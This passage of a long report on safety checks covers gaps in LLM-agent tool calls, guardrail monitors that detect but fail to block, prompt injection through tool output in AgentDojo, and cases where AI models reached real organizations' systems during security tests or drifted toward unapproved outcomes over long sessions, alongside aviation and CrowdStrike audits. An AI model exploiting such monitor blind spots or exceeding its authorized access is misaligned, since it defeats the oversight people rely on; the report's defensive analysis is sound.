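The delay was related to the danger. An Enactor has to wait when another is updating the same endpoint, so long delays are most likely when something else is changing the addresses. The problem was similar at LaGuardia, where the snow that settled on the wings also slowed traffic and closed another runway. An estimate of the risk based on the usual delay and the usual rate of change will be too low if both increase together.

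### Gaps between an agent's tool calls

Programmers call this kind of fault a "time-of-check to time-of-use" (TOCTOU) vulnerability. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

The fault can also affect language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and uses tools such as a calendar or a payment service. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar, then book it after somebody else has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of test tasks for this problem, in *Mind the Gap*. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed tasks about a different kind of attack and tasks that need only one tool call, which left 66. They examined these by hand and found that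 56 contained a possible gap, where one call reads information and a later call assumes that it has not changed.

They tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the main language model.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | Stops the agent and alerts the user before a risky sequence of tool calls | Detected 25% of vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own call sequences and 14% in the agent's |
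| Tool fusing | Runs two calls as a single operation | Average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

The monitor missed most cases because it assessed risk only from descriptions of the tools. The researchers also considered the user's request and the agent's plan when they assigned their labels. The monitor therefore lacked information it needed to tell a safe sequence from a vulnerable one.

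With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If both figures cover all 66 tasks, this is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too few to say much about how well the combination works. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, and the paper does not explain the difference. The shorter gap between the check and the action is a clearer result. The hand-made labels mark opportunities for something to go wrong, so they do not measure how often an agent would cause harm.

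*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines a gap within a single step of agents that use a web browser, which arises when the page changes after the agent chooses a button but before the click arrives. Fusing two tool calls would not remove this gap, because it occurs inside one of them. A survey of security research, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the browser study found the problem to be common and exploitable in ten open-source agents. The survey placed only two papers in its category for this problem, so the evidence on agents is still thin.

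### The chance of a change during a delay

The *m*/*r* limit suits a state that worsens gradually, such as the condition of a wing in snow. A calendar entry or an address record can change all at once, so it has no margin to use up. If such changes happen at random, it is still possible to calculate the probability that one occurs between the check and the action.

Let λ be the average number of changes per second and *d* the delay in seconds. Divide the delay into *n* short slices, each with a probability of about λ*d*/*n* of containing a change. The probability that no slice contains one is (1 − λ*d*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−λ*d*) as the slices get shorter. The probability of at least one change is therefore:

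1 − e^(−λ*d*)

This is an upper limit on the probability that the check's result becomes wrong, since some changes are harmless. The table uses the two gaps that Lilienthal and Hong measured and a ten-minute gap, as might occur while an agent waits for a person to approve its action. The rates of change are invented.

| Delay | One change a minute | One change an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | 0.12% | 0.002% |
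| 1.7 seconds | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 10 minutes | Over 99.9% | 15% |

Small probabilities add up over many actions. With one change an hour and a gap of 1.7 seconds between the check and the action, an agent that acts 1,000 times has a 38% chance of at least one change during a gap. With the shorter gap, the chance is about 2%. Human approval may catch other errors, but waiting for it can make the gap much longer.

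The formula assumes that changes occur independently of the check, but an attacker can watch for the check and make the change immediately afterwards. A gap of 0.07 seconds is too short for a person to exploit by hand but may be long enough for a program.

### Ways to close the gap

Checking again just before the action reduces *d*. The first Enactor could have compared the plans again before updating each endpoint, which would probably have prevented the outage but required many more comparisons. A small gap would still have remained between each comparison and the update. At an airport, inspecting the wings closely takes time and requires someone outside the aircraft. The NTSB also wanted airports to de-ice aircraft nearer the runway, which shortens the delay but requires space and cooperation between competing airlines.

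Frequent checks can also cause problems. Later in the Amazon outage, an automatic health check tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. Its results alternated between failure and success, so it repeatedly removed working equipment from service. The extra activity slowed the checking system, which caused it to remove more capacity until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

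Software can eliminate the gap by making the check and the action one indivisible step. For example, an Enactor could send the instruction "replace the current plan only if it is older than this one", and the address system would do the comparison and the replacement together. It would then reject an old plan however long the Enactor had waited. AWS has said it will fix the fault and add protections before turning the automation back on, but it has not said which method it will use.

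Combining the check and the action into one step works only if one system controls both the condition and the action, and no system can do that for a wing inspection and a take-off. For agents, combining two tool calls saves time partly because the language model no longer interprets the first result before making the second call. That is acceptable if a fixed rule can decide whether to proceed, such as whether a one-hour slot is still free, but it is a poor choice if the model has to read a document and judge whether acting on it is sensible.

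Another approach is to lock the state so nothing can change it until the action is over. The NTSB's report quotes a 1939 lecture in which the safety engineer Jerome Lederer described airlines covering the wings of parked aircraft with tarpaulins. A tarpaulin keeps snow off the wings, but it must be removed before the aircraft can fly. In software, a lock makes every other program wait, and if the program holding the lock stalls, it can stop the others too.

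An expiry time avoids an indefinite wait and makes the age of a check explicit, but it is hard to choose. People will act on stale results if it is too long and repeat checks that were still good if it is too short. If many checks expire at once, renewing them can also overload the system responsible. Amazon's system for managing rented computers holds a temporary lease on each physical server, which it renews by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage. After DynamoDB recovered, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before the system could finish them. Engineers needed three more hours, until 5:28 a.m., to restore all the leases.

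Monitoring can also continue during the action, but it helps only if it detects the change while stopping is still possible. The NTSB regarded ice sensors built into the wing as promising because they could warn a crew without a visual inspection. But an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching something, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots. In these cases, designers need to plan a safer way to end the action, such as putting the load down first, and the alarm has to come early enough to leave time for it.

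## Checks on software updates and AI agents

A software check usually examines a description of an action, such as a configuration file or a proposed tool call, before another program carries out the action. Running the check immediately before the action keeps the result from being out of date, but the check can still pass a harmful action if the description differs from what the other program will do. Even a correct result has no effect unless it reaches the part of the system that can stop the action.

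### One field too many

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company sends out new detection rules separately from the sensor's code so it can respond quickly to new attacks. Each rule is a list of patterns, which the sensor compares with a list of values describing an event on the computer.

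CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition file for one kind of rule listed 21 fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Before each release, the Content Validator compared the new rules with the definition file. The rules for 19 July used 21 fields, so they passed. The validator did not compare them with the sensor code that would run them.

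The mismatch had been in the sensor since February without causing harm. Earlier rules had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed a 21st value. One of the two rules released on 19 July had a specific pattern there. The sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested this kind of rule before using it, but all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a separate stress test used a rule that matched any value. The first rules sent to customers also had the wildcard, and they worked. The tests and these first rules would have had the same results whether the sensor supplied 20 values or 21, so they could not reveal that it supplied only 20.

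CrowdStrike has since added several checks. When engineers build the sensor, a tool now compares the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code. The sensor itself checks the length of the list before reading from it. The company also extended its testing to run every new rule in the part of the sensor that interprets rules. This covers more causes of failure than counting fields does, because it uses the real program instead of a description of it.

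New rules now go to a small group of machines before the rest. Like the acceleration monitor for aircraft, this staged release measures an outcome, so it can catch faults that nobody listed, although a few machines may have to crash first.

### A match that blocked nothing

CrowdStrike's validator gave the wrong answer, but a monitor can also fail to prevent harm when the system does not act on its correct answer. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reproduced such a fault in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety rules to language-model applications. A detector correctly found a forbidden text pattern in the model's output, but the toolkit let the output through because its code did not connect the detector's result to the decision to block. A later version added the connection and blocked the same text.

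Liao uses a test called a canary contract to confirm such failures. The canary is a harmless marker that the monitor should catch, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a made-up password. The test puts the canary in the part of the software that a repair changed, then runs the versions before and after the repair. The table shows the test's five parts for NeMo Guardrails.

| Part of the contract | NeMo Guardrails |
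|---|---|
| Pair of versions | The version before the repair and the repaired one |
| Intended protection | Block any output that matches the forbidden pattern |
| Canary | An output containing text that matches |
| Visibility check | Did the detector report a match? Yes in both versions |
| Decision check | Did the toolkit block the output? No before the repair, yes after it |

The marker has to appear only in the field under test. If a tester puts it in every field, the monitor may catch it in another one, and the faulty version will pass. For the same reason, a general collection of harmful prompts is a poor way to find these faults.

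The test needs to check both whether the monitor has the evidence and whether the system acts on it. Liao compared the full contract with simpler tests on five of the confirmed cases. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five because the applications otherwise worked normally. A visibility check alone was not enough for NeMo Guardrails or Haystack, another framework, because in both the monitor had the evidence but the system did not act on it.

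### Four families of failure

Liao confirmed 18 failures in 11 project groups, with code in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. Liao sorted the failures into four families by the first assumption that failed on the evidence path.

| Family | Cases | Assumption that failed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence is attached to the object the monitor reads | The policy analyser Invariant matched a forbidden tool call nested inside a message. Only the outer message carried the label "pending", so the software discarded the violation as not pending. |
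| Adapter | 5 | A positive result leads to an action | The detector in NeMo Guardrails reported a match, but the toolkit did not block the output. |
| Authority | 4 | The monitor reads the record that controls the action | The structured data contains a tool call, while a text field for the same event looks harmless. The policy reads the text. |
| Surface | 4 | The monitor covers every form of input | A monitor inspects text messages, but the request also contains an image or a live stream that the framework adds after the inspection. |

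The text field in the authority example is a proxy signal, like the valve light at Three Mile Island.

Fourteen of the 18 failures affected a point where the software enforces a policy. Five let through content that the repaired version blocks or rewrites, three bypassed a stop or a request for human approval, and six left a safety function, limit or policy update without effect. The tests for these 14 vary in strength. In seven, a real action went wrong. In six, the fault appeared at a configured enforcement point, and one used an artificial program in place of the next step. In the other four failures, the missing evidence would have gone to a verifier, a safety prompt or a log.

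In nine of the 18 cases, the older version already had a protection that should have worked. In eight, the framework had begun to support a new form of input that an existing policy did not yet cover. Liao puts the remaining case in neither group. None of the cases shows that the monitor worked in an earlier version and then broke.

The sample does not measure how common these failures are. Liao chose cases that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result every time. Each case also needed a public repair, which excluded unnoticed faults. Screening 195 public references to possible failures added only nine of the 18 cases, so dividing 18 by 195 would not give a meaningful rate.

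In a further search, a random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case. A later review covered 300 recently closed changes, using rules fixed in advance. A keyword search selected 27 candidates, of which Liao confirmed one, excluded 23 and left three unresolved. These figures suggest that such repairs are uncommon among code changes. They are weak evidence of how many monitors have the fault, because a project that never tests the path won't find the fault and so won't repair it.

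### A gate for robots driven by language models

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a six-stage system that checks ordinary-language commands before a robot acts on them. It uses descriptions of both the command and the robot's surroundings.

1. A language model lists possible hazards. It considers the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving.
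2. The software matches each hazard to a template written by people, which contains the conditions that would prevent it.
3. A fixed set of rules authorizes the command, rejects it or defers it to a person. The rules reject a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. They defer if a hazard has no template or if critical information is missing.
4. For an authorized command, the software combines the templates' conditions into a safety contract, and a planner writes a plan that should satisfy it.
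5. A verifier works through the plan step by step in a simplified model of the scene and checks the contract at each step.
6. While the robot is moving, a monitor checks the contract again and stops the robot if anything violates it.

The contract contains three kinds of condition. A guard must be true before a particular action, an invariant must hold throughout the task, and an abort condition describes a danger that requires the robot to stop immediately. If the command is to carry hot coffee, a guard might require a lid on the cup before the robot lifts it. An invariant might require the robot to keep a certain distance from people, and an abort condition might require it to stop if the cup starts to tip.

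To evaluate these conditions, SafeGate needs the type, position and properties of each object, including whether it is hot, sharp or sealed. It also uses the layout of the rooms, the positions and postures of the people present, and a user profile that includes age group and mobility. The verifier tracks where the robot is, what it is holding, how close it is to people, and which doors and appliances are open or switched on.

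The researchers tested the first three stages on 230 artificial commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command directly and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands or plans against constraints.

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
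| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate authorized 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones. It used GPT-4o as its language model, so the improvement over GPT-4o alone came from the structure around the model. SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, defined as those for which the right response was to ask for more information. It asked in fewer than a third of those cases. Obi and colleagues write that it could resolve some of the others by structured reasoning, but they do not report how many of those decisions were correct.

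In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous test tasks, while RoboGuard authorized 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a gate that refused every command would have scored just as well. The researchers report only that SafeGate was useful on a physical robot, and they give no figures.

The main gap is in the first stage. If none of the rules for rejecting or deferring applies, SafeGate authorizes the command. A hazard that the language model leaves out therefore gets no template and no condition in the contract, and the later stages do not check for it. The same happens if the scene description omits a person. The benchmark supplied each scene as text, so its results do not show whether a robot's cameras would have produced an accurate description.

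Checks can also miss conditions when written safety rules are translated into tests. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to turn laboratory rules into monitors for robots. For example, under a rule against mixing a chemical with bleach, the monitor checks what is in the destination container before the robot pours. The monitor reads the contents, volume and temperature of each container as the robot works.

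On rules from sources that the translator had not trained on, the condition it produced exactly matched the human version only 23.1% of the time. In a simulated laboratory, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with monitors from the full system, compared with 39.5% with monitors from an untrained version of the translator.

### What a gate can enforce

An agent's gate decides whether to allow each tool call before it happens. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves which policies such a gate can enforce if it must block every violation and never interfere with a compliant sequence of actions. Every violation of the policy must become definite at a particular action, and the gate needs enough memory and the right tests to recognize that action when the agent proposes it.

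A spending cap meets these requirements because the gate can keep a running total and block any transfer that would exceed the cap. A ban on sending email after the user withdraws access also meets them. But a gate cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because it cannot determine whether the confirmation will come when the agent proposes the payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed. The designer can avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

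Some policies are also hard to check for mistakes. For example, a policy may contain a rule that can never take effect and so never triggers the gate. Ray proves that no tool can always detect such rules if the policy language lets rules increase, decrease and test two counters for zero. For a simpler language that can still express spending caps and withdrawn access, a program can always determine whether a rule can take effect, although it may take a long time.

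These proofs assume that the gate receives correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. In practice a fallible classifier answers them, often another language model known as a judge. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to show that for given information and a given rate of misses, there is a minimum rate of false alarms. Combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it. This extends the argument about two states with the same reading to readings that are only more likely in one state than in the other.

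In an experiment with the AgentDojo benchmark, Ray made 123 pairs of cases with exactly the same action and instruction. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from text that a tool had returned, which has no authority to direct the agent. A judge that reads only the action and the instruction cannot do better than chance (50%).

When the judges also received the source of the instruction, the judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized case as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs. The judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1%, and the one with half a billion stayed at 50%. The source was necessary to tell the cases apart, but only the largest judge used it well.

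Misleading text can also change a judge's verdict on the same request. When Ray added a short piece of such text to what 11 judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them.

### What happens after a block

Blocking one action does not end the agent's work, because the agent may propose another. Suppose a gate misses each harmful proposal with probability β, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *H* harmful proposals gets through is:

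1 − (1 − β)^*H*

If a gate misses 5% of harmful proposals and each miss is independent, an agent that makes 20 such proposals has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real proposals are not independent, because an agent may change its approach after the gate blocks it. The agent's behaviour without a gate is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour with one.

Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Logs recorded without a gate are the same for both agents, so no analysis of those logs can predict which one the gate will make safe.

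Ray also ran a small language-model agent through AgentDojo with and without a gate. In these tasks an attack succeeds if text hidden in a tool's output gets the agent to do something the user did not ask for.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 runs | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
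| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls, and the agent completed fewer of its tasks. With the larger judge, attacks fell from 45 to 30, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Chance could also explain some of these successes if the agent's output varied from run to run.

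### Attempts and completed effects

If an agent can continue after the monitor blocks an action, the monitor needs to distinguish actions the agent attempted from those it carried out. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before it applies a fix, the agent must have recent approval and a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the system to restore if the fix goes wrong.

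If the monitor counted attempted actions as completed, a failed attempt to save a checkpoint would satisfy the rule even though no checkpoint existed. Blocked requests can cause the opposite problem if the monitor treats any unapproved request as a permanent violation and the gate blocks everything while a violation exists. After one blocked request, the agent could never apply the fix, even with approval. Resetting the monitor after each block would let the agent continue but could also erase a record that someone had granted or withdrawn approval.

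Ferrando's solution records both kinds of event and uses them differently. A checkpoint or approval counts only when it is complete, but the gate examines a fix when the agent proposes it. Blocked requests remain in the audit log, so people can still see what the agent tried to do.

With this separation, Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions.

- Every effect passes through the gate.
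- The gate handles one action at a time and uses the true record of completed effects.
- The gate rejects every action that would make the record unsafe.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, actually stops the action.

The proof goes one action at a time. The record starts empty, which is safe. A blocked action leaves it unchanged, and the gate allows an action only if the record will still be safe afterwards. The second condition matters when an agent can do several things at once. For example, under a $100 cap, two $60 transfers may each pass if the gate checks both before either is complete.

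The record must also identify which task an approval belongs to. In a small test by Ferrando, an agent made eight requests to send incident reports, six of them unsafe. With the full record, the gate blocked all six and allowed the two safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident's identity from the record, approval for one incident counted for another, and one unsafe report was sent. When the monitor received events only from the reporting tool, it had no evidence of approval and blocked both safe reports. Ferrando constructed these requests to show particular faults, so the counts do not estimate how often those faults would happen in practice.

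### Two conditions outside the single action

An accurate description of the next action may still omit the condition that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model that worked on its own for long periods inside the company. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, and a check on single actions did not observe where the sequence was leading.

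OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company considered the missed ones minor. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so it is hard to tell how much the monitor improved coverage.

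The other condition is whether a test environment is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. The test environment had an internet connection, although Anthropic and its testing partner believed it had none. They had not carefully validated every access path before the tests began.

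The same command can be harmless in a sealed environment and an attack on a real company in a connected one, so a check that examines only the command cannot distinguish these cases. In this case, the models' instructions also described the environment incorrectly, stating that it had no internet access.

Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. That count includes only runs in which a model got into real systems, so the number of runs with an open connection could be higher. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. That check has to cover every route out of the environment, because one connection may be open even if another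 is blocked.

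## Auditing coverage by listing the conditions an action depends on

Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify isolation only after its models had broken into real systems. A coverage audit can find conditions like isolation before an incident. The auditor lists everything that must be true for an action to end safely, then works out which of these the monitor observes.

### The audit step by step

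1. Define the action and its safe outcome. For a take-off, the outcome might be that the aircraft either climbs away with its normal margins or stops on the runway. A looser definition, such as getting airborne undamaged, would count the Belfast take-off as a success.
2. List the success conditions.
3. For each condition, record the signal the monitor reads, the inference drawn from it, when the monitor is active, how old the data may be, what response follows, and what the check shares with the system it checks.
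4. Close every blank by adding or changing a check, or write down why the blank is acceptable.

The table shows part of an audit for an airliner that has the ordinary take-off warning but none of the newer monitors.

| Success condition | Signal read | Inference | When active | Maximum age | Response | Shared with the system checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps set for take-off | Flap position sensors | Flaps are in the approved range | On the ground, throttles advanced | Live | Stop | Electrical power |
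| Speeds fit the true weight | Results from two tablets | Results that match are right | Before departure | None set | Recalculate | A weight that one pilot reads aloud |
| Engines give the planned thrust | Fan-speed needle and its marker | A needle at the marker means enough thrust | Take-off roll | Live | Add thrust or stop | The temperature entry behind both |
| Wings free of ice | Inspection from outside | A wing that looks clean is clean | After de-icing | Five minutes | De-ice again | Nothing |
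| Right runway, and long enough | None | None | Never | None | None | None |

The bottom row has no monitor. The crew may check the runway signs and the compass, but that check also needs its own entries, including what happens at night or when the crew are busy.

A row can be completely filled in and still miss an unsafe condition. The row for the tablet comparison lists a signal, a time and a response, and only the last column shows why the comparison failed at Malpensa. The auditor can test each row by trying to describe an unsafe state that would leave the signal unchanged. If the auditor can describe one, the row needs another signal or a written justification.

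The reasons given for accepting a weak safeguard need the same scrutiny. The FAA accepted a poor indicator light for failures of the MD-82's take-off warning, partly because pilots had other ways to check their flaps. But the warning existed for crews who had missed those checks, so the FAA was relying on the same checks that the warning was meant to back up.

### Three ways to generate the list

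The audit depends on its second step, and engineers have several methods for it. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, in four ways. For the action of raising an aircraft's nose at take-off, the answers might be:

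- The pilot does not raise the nose, and the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.
- The pilot raises the nose when the wings cannot support the aircraft, for example because of ice.
- The pilot raises it too early and the tail hits the runway, or too late to clear an obstacle.
- The pilot stops pulling too soon to climb, or pulls for so long that the wing stalls.

Next, the analysts write causal scenarios for each answer. A pilot may raise the nose too early because the crew calculated the speed from a wrong weight, or because the airspeed display reads too high. The nose can also rise without any command. At Anchorage in October 2004, according to EASA, an MD-11's nose rose as soon as the crew applied full power, and its tail hit the runway. The crew had calculated the aircraft's balance with the centre landing gear down but were taking off with it up. Reversing each scenario gives a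 success condition, so the list now includes a correct weight, a valid airspeed and a load in the right place.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each one, the analysts ask how it can fail, what happens as a result, and how anybody would notice. For the circuit breaker that investigators suspected after the Detroit crash, one entry would look like this:

| Question | Entry |
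|---|---|
| Part | Circuit breaker P-40 |
| Failure | Closed, but passes no current |
| Immediate effect | One power supply in the warning unit goes dead |
| Effect on the aircraft | No take-off warning, and no stall warning for the captain |
| How anyone would notice | Only by testing the warning |

McDonnell Douglas's analysis got the last entry wrong. FMEA is well suited to finding latent failures if the analysts fill in that entry correctly, but it is less suited to an accident like the one at Malpensa, where no part broke.

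ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, deals with systems that cause harm without a fault, because their specification or sensors are inadequate. Its central term is the triggering condition, a feature of a driving situation that sets off the unsafe behaviour. Engineers can search for triggering conditions by starting from a known weakness and asking which situations would expose it, or by starting from a catalogue of road situations and asking how the vehicle would respond to each.

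Applied to the Cruise crash, a search from the weakness might run as follows.

1. The car's own body hides objects close to it from some of the laser scanners.
2. This matters if a collision leaves a person low on the ground against the car, which is the triggering condition.
3. The software may then place the person at the wrong side of the car, or lose track of them.
4. The car may pull over while the person is underneath.
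5. The engineers change the software so that the car stays still after such a collision, then test it in that situation and in similar ones.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) applied two of these methods to a system that helps a car avoid hitting whatever is in front of it. The results were broadly similar, but each method missed some hazards that the other found. FMEA found more hazards from failed components, while STPA found more from software errors and slightly more from interactions between components. One case study cannot establish which method is better in general, but these differences fit the methods' starting points and are a reason to use both.

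### From a condition to a monitor

After the conditions are listed, someone still has to decide what to measure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive monitors from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They ask, for each element of the argument, what could happen during operation to defeat it. For each answer they define what to monitor, a criterion for judging the data, and a trigger that shows the argument no longer holds.

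Their example is part of a simplified safety case for a self-driving car.

| Claim | What would defeat it | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The object detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road than the requirement allows | Missed detections across the fleet in a set period |
| The tests cover the conditions the car will meet | The car meets conditions the developers did not predict | Observations of where and how the car operates |
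| The test vehicle represents the real one | Somebody changes the real vehicle after its release | Reports of changes to the vehicle |

Monitors in this sense can be office procedures as well as sensors. Each one checks a particular claim in the safety case, so an auditor can see which claims have no monitor. The method is weak in the first row, because a detector cannot report an object it missed. That information has to come from another sensor, from people who review the recordings, or from a crash report. Such a monitor may also need weeks of data, so it can show that a pre-action check has become unreliable but is too slow to replace one. If the safety case makes no claim about a condition, the method has no claim to test.

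Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, use STPA to identify hazardous scenarios, simulate them to find the boundary between safe and unsafe operation, and then write monitors that check for that boundary. They tried the method on a simplified automatic braking system, which combines radar and camera data to estimate the distance and closing speed of the most important object ahead. As the object gets closer, the system warns the driver, brakes partially in two stages and then brakes fully.

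One hazard is an unsafe distance to that object, and one unsafe control action is failing to brake when a collision is imminent. Gautham and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups and assign a type of monitor to each. A data monitor checks incoming sensor data, a network monitor checks for communication delays and faults, and a functional monitor checks whether the controller's outputs fit its inputs.

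The split matters because of how the requirement is worded. The controller must brake when an object is approaching and the controller detects an imminent collision. Under a literal reading, a controller that never detects the collision meets this requirement by doing nothing. A functional monitor that checked only the requirement would raise no alarm, so another monitor has to check the detection itself.

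Context can change which action is safe. Braking at a given moment may prevent a collision on a dry road but come too late on snow. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can add the state of the road to the list of conditions that safe braking depends on, but the monitor still needs a signal that differs between dry road and snow.

### EASA's audit of take-off errors

EASA's proposal for new take-off monitors includes a large audit based on recorded events. EASA collected 118 occurrences from 1998 to 2023 in which a crew used wrong take-off figures or started from the wrong place. Eighteen were accidents, five of which were fatal and killed 283 people in total. EASA assigned each occurrence to one error type, and these types fall into five classes.

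| Class of error | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Runway or starting position | 55 |
| Weight or balance | 45 |
| Temperature used to set the thrust | 10 |
| Configuration or thrust selection | 6 |
| Take-off speeds | 2 |

In 26 of the position errors, the crew started from the wrong place. In another 23, they started where they intended, but the take-off figures were for a different starting point. In 14 of the weight errors, someone used the aircraft's weight without fuel as its take-off weight.

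EASA then considered four kinds of on-board check.

- A parameter check looks for impossible or inconsistent entries in the flight computer, such as speeds too low for the weight. It can repeat the check after engine start, when the actual fuel quantity is available, and compare the real flap and trim positions with the planned ones during taxi.
- A position check compares the runway and starting point with the plan.
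- An acceleration monitor measures performance during the take-off roll. The Airbus version gives a warning if acceleration is more than 15% below the expected value when the aircraft reaches 90 knots.
- A weight and balance system measures the load on the landing gear.

For every occurrence, EASA judged whether each check could have detected the error in time.

| Check | Occurrences detected | Share of 118 |
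|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 35 | 30% |
| Position | 61 | 52% |
| Acceleration | 50 | 42% |
| Weight and balance | 17 | 14% |
| Parameters or position | 93 | 79% |
| Parameters, position or acceleration | 105 | 89% |
| Any of the four | 113 | 96% |

The counts for the single checks add up to more than 118 because many errors would trigger more than one check. EASA judged that each of the first three checks would have detected the Belfast temperature error. Only the position check would have helped at Lexington.

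The figure for weight and balance systems is low even though 45 of the errors involved weight or balance, apparently because EASA compared the measured weight with the one in the flight computer. In at least five cases, including the Boeing 777 freighter at Paris in 2015, the crew had entered the correct weight in the flight computer but used a wrong one to calculate speeds and thrust. The measured weight would have matched the flight computer's, so EASA marked the system as no help. A parameter check would have worked, because speeds for a lighter aircraft do not fit the correct weight.

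At East Midlands Airport in December 2023, by contrast, the crew of a Boeing 737 used the load sheet from the previous flight, apparently for both the take-off calculation and the flight computer, and the tail hit the ground. EASA judged that a parameter check would have missed the error because the two entries agreed, but that a weight measurement would have caught it. If the aircraft also compared its measured weight with the weight used in the take-off calculation, the same sensor would cover both kinds of mistake.

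### How far to trust the 89 per cent

In an earlier document, EASA counted 85 occurrences between 2007 and 2022 and judged that design solutions could have prevented 80 of them, or 94%. EASA considered all four kinds of check in that count, so the 94% is comparable to the 96% in the later table, not the 89%. The later list covers more years, and all five fatal accidents in it happened before 2007.

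Both documents describe detectable errors as preventable, but a warning prevents an accident only if it comes early enough and the crew respond correctly. At Sofia in October 2012, an Airbus A319 began its take-off on a taxiway. Its position-warning system gave no warning because it required a speed of 40 knots, and the aircraft reached only 37 before stopping on the controller's instructions. EASA still counts this as an error that a position check could detect, which is fair as a statement about what such checks can do in general.

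The percentages also count every occurrence equally, but a check that adds few occurrences may account for a large share of the deaths. The parameter and position checks would have detected the errors in three of the fatal accidents, which killed 139 of the 283 people who died, or 49%. The acceleration monitor adds only 12 occurrences, but one of them is the 2003 crash of an overloaded Boeing 727 at Cotonou, Benin, which killed 141 people. The crew had no information about the aircraft's weight. With the monitor, the share of deaths rises to 99%. This result depends heavily on that one accident and on EASA's judgement that the monitor would have detected the overload.

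### The option EASA chose

EASA compared several possible rules and scored each for safety and cost.

| Option | Score for new designs | Score for new aircraft of existing designs |
|---|---|---|
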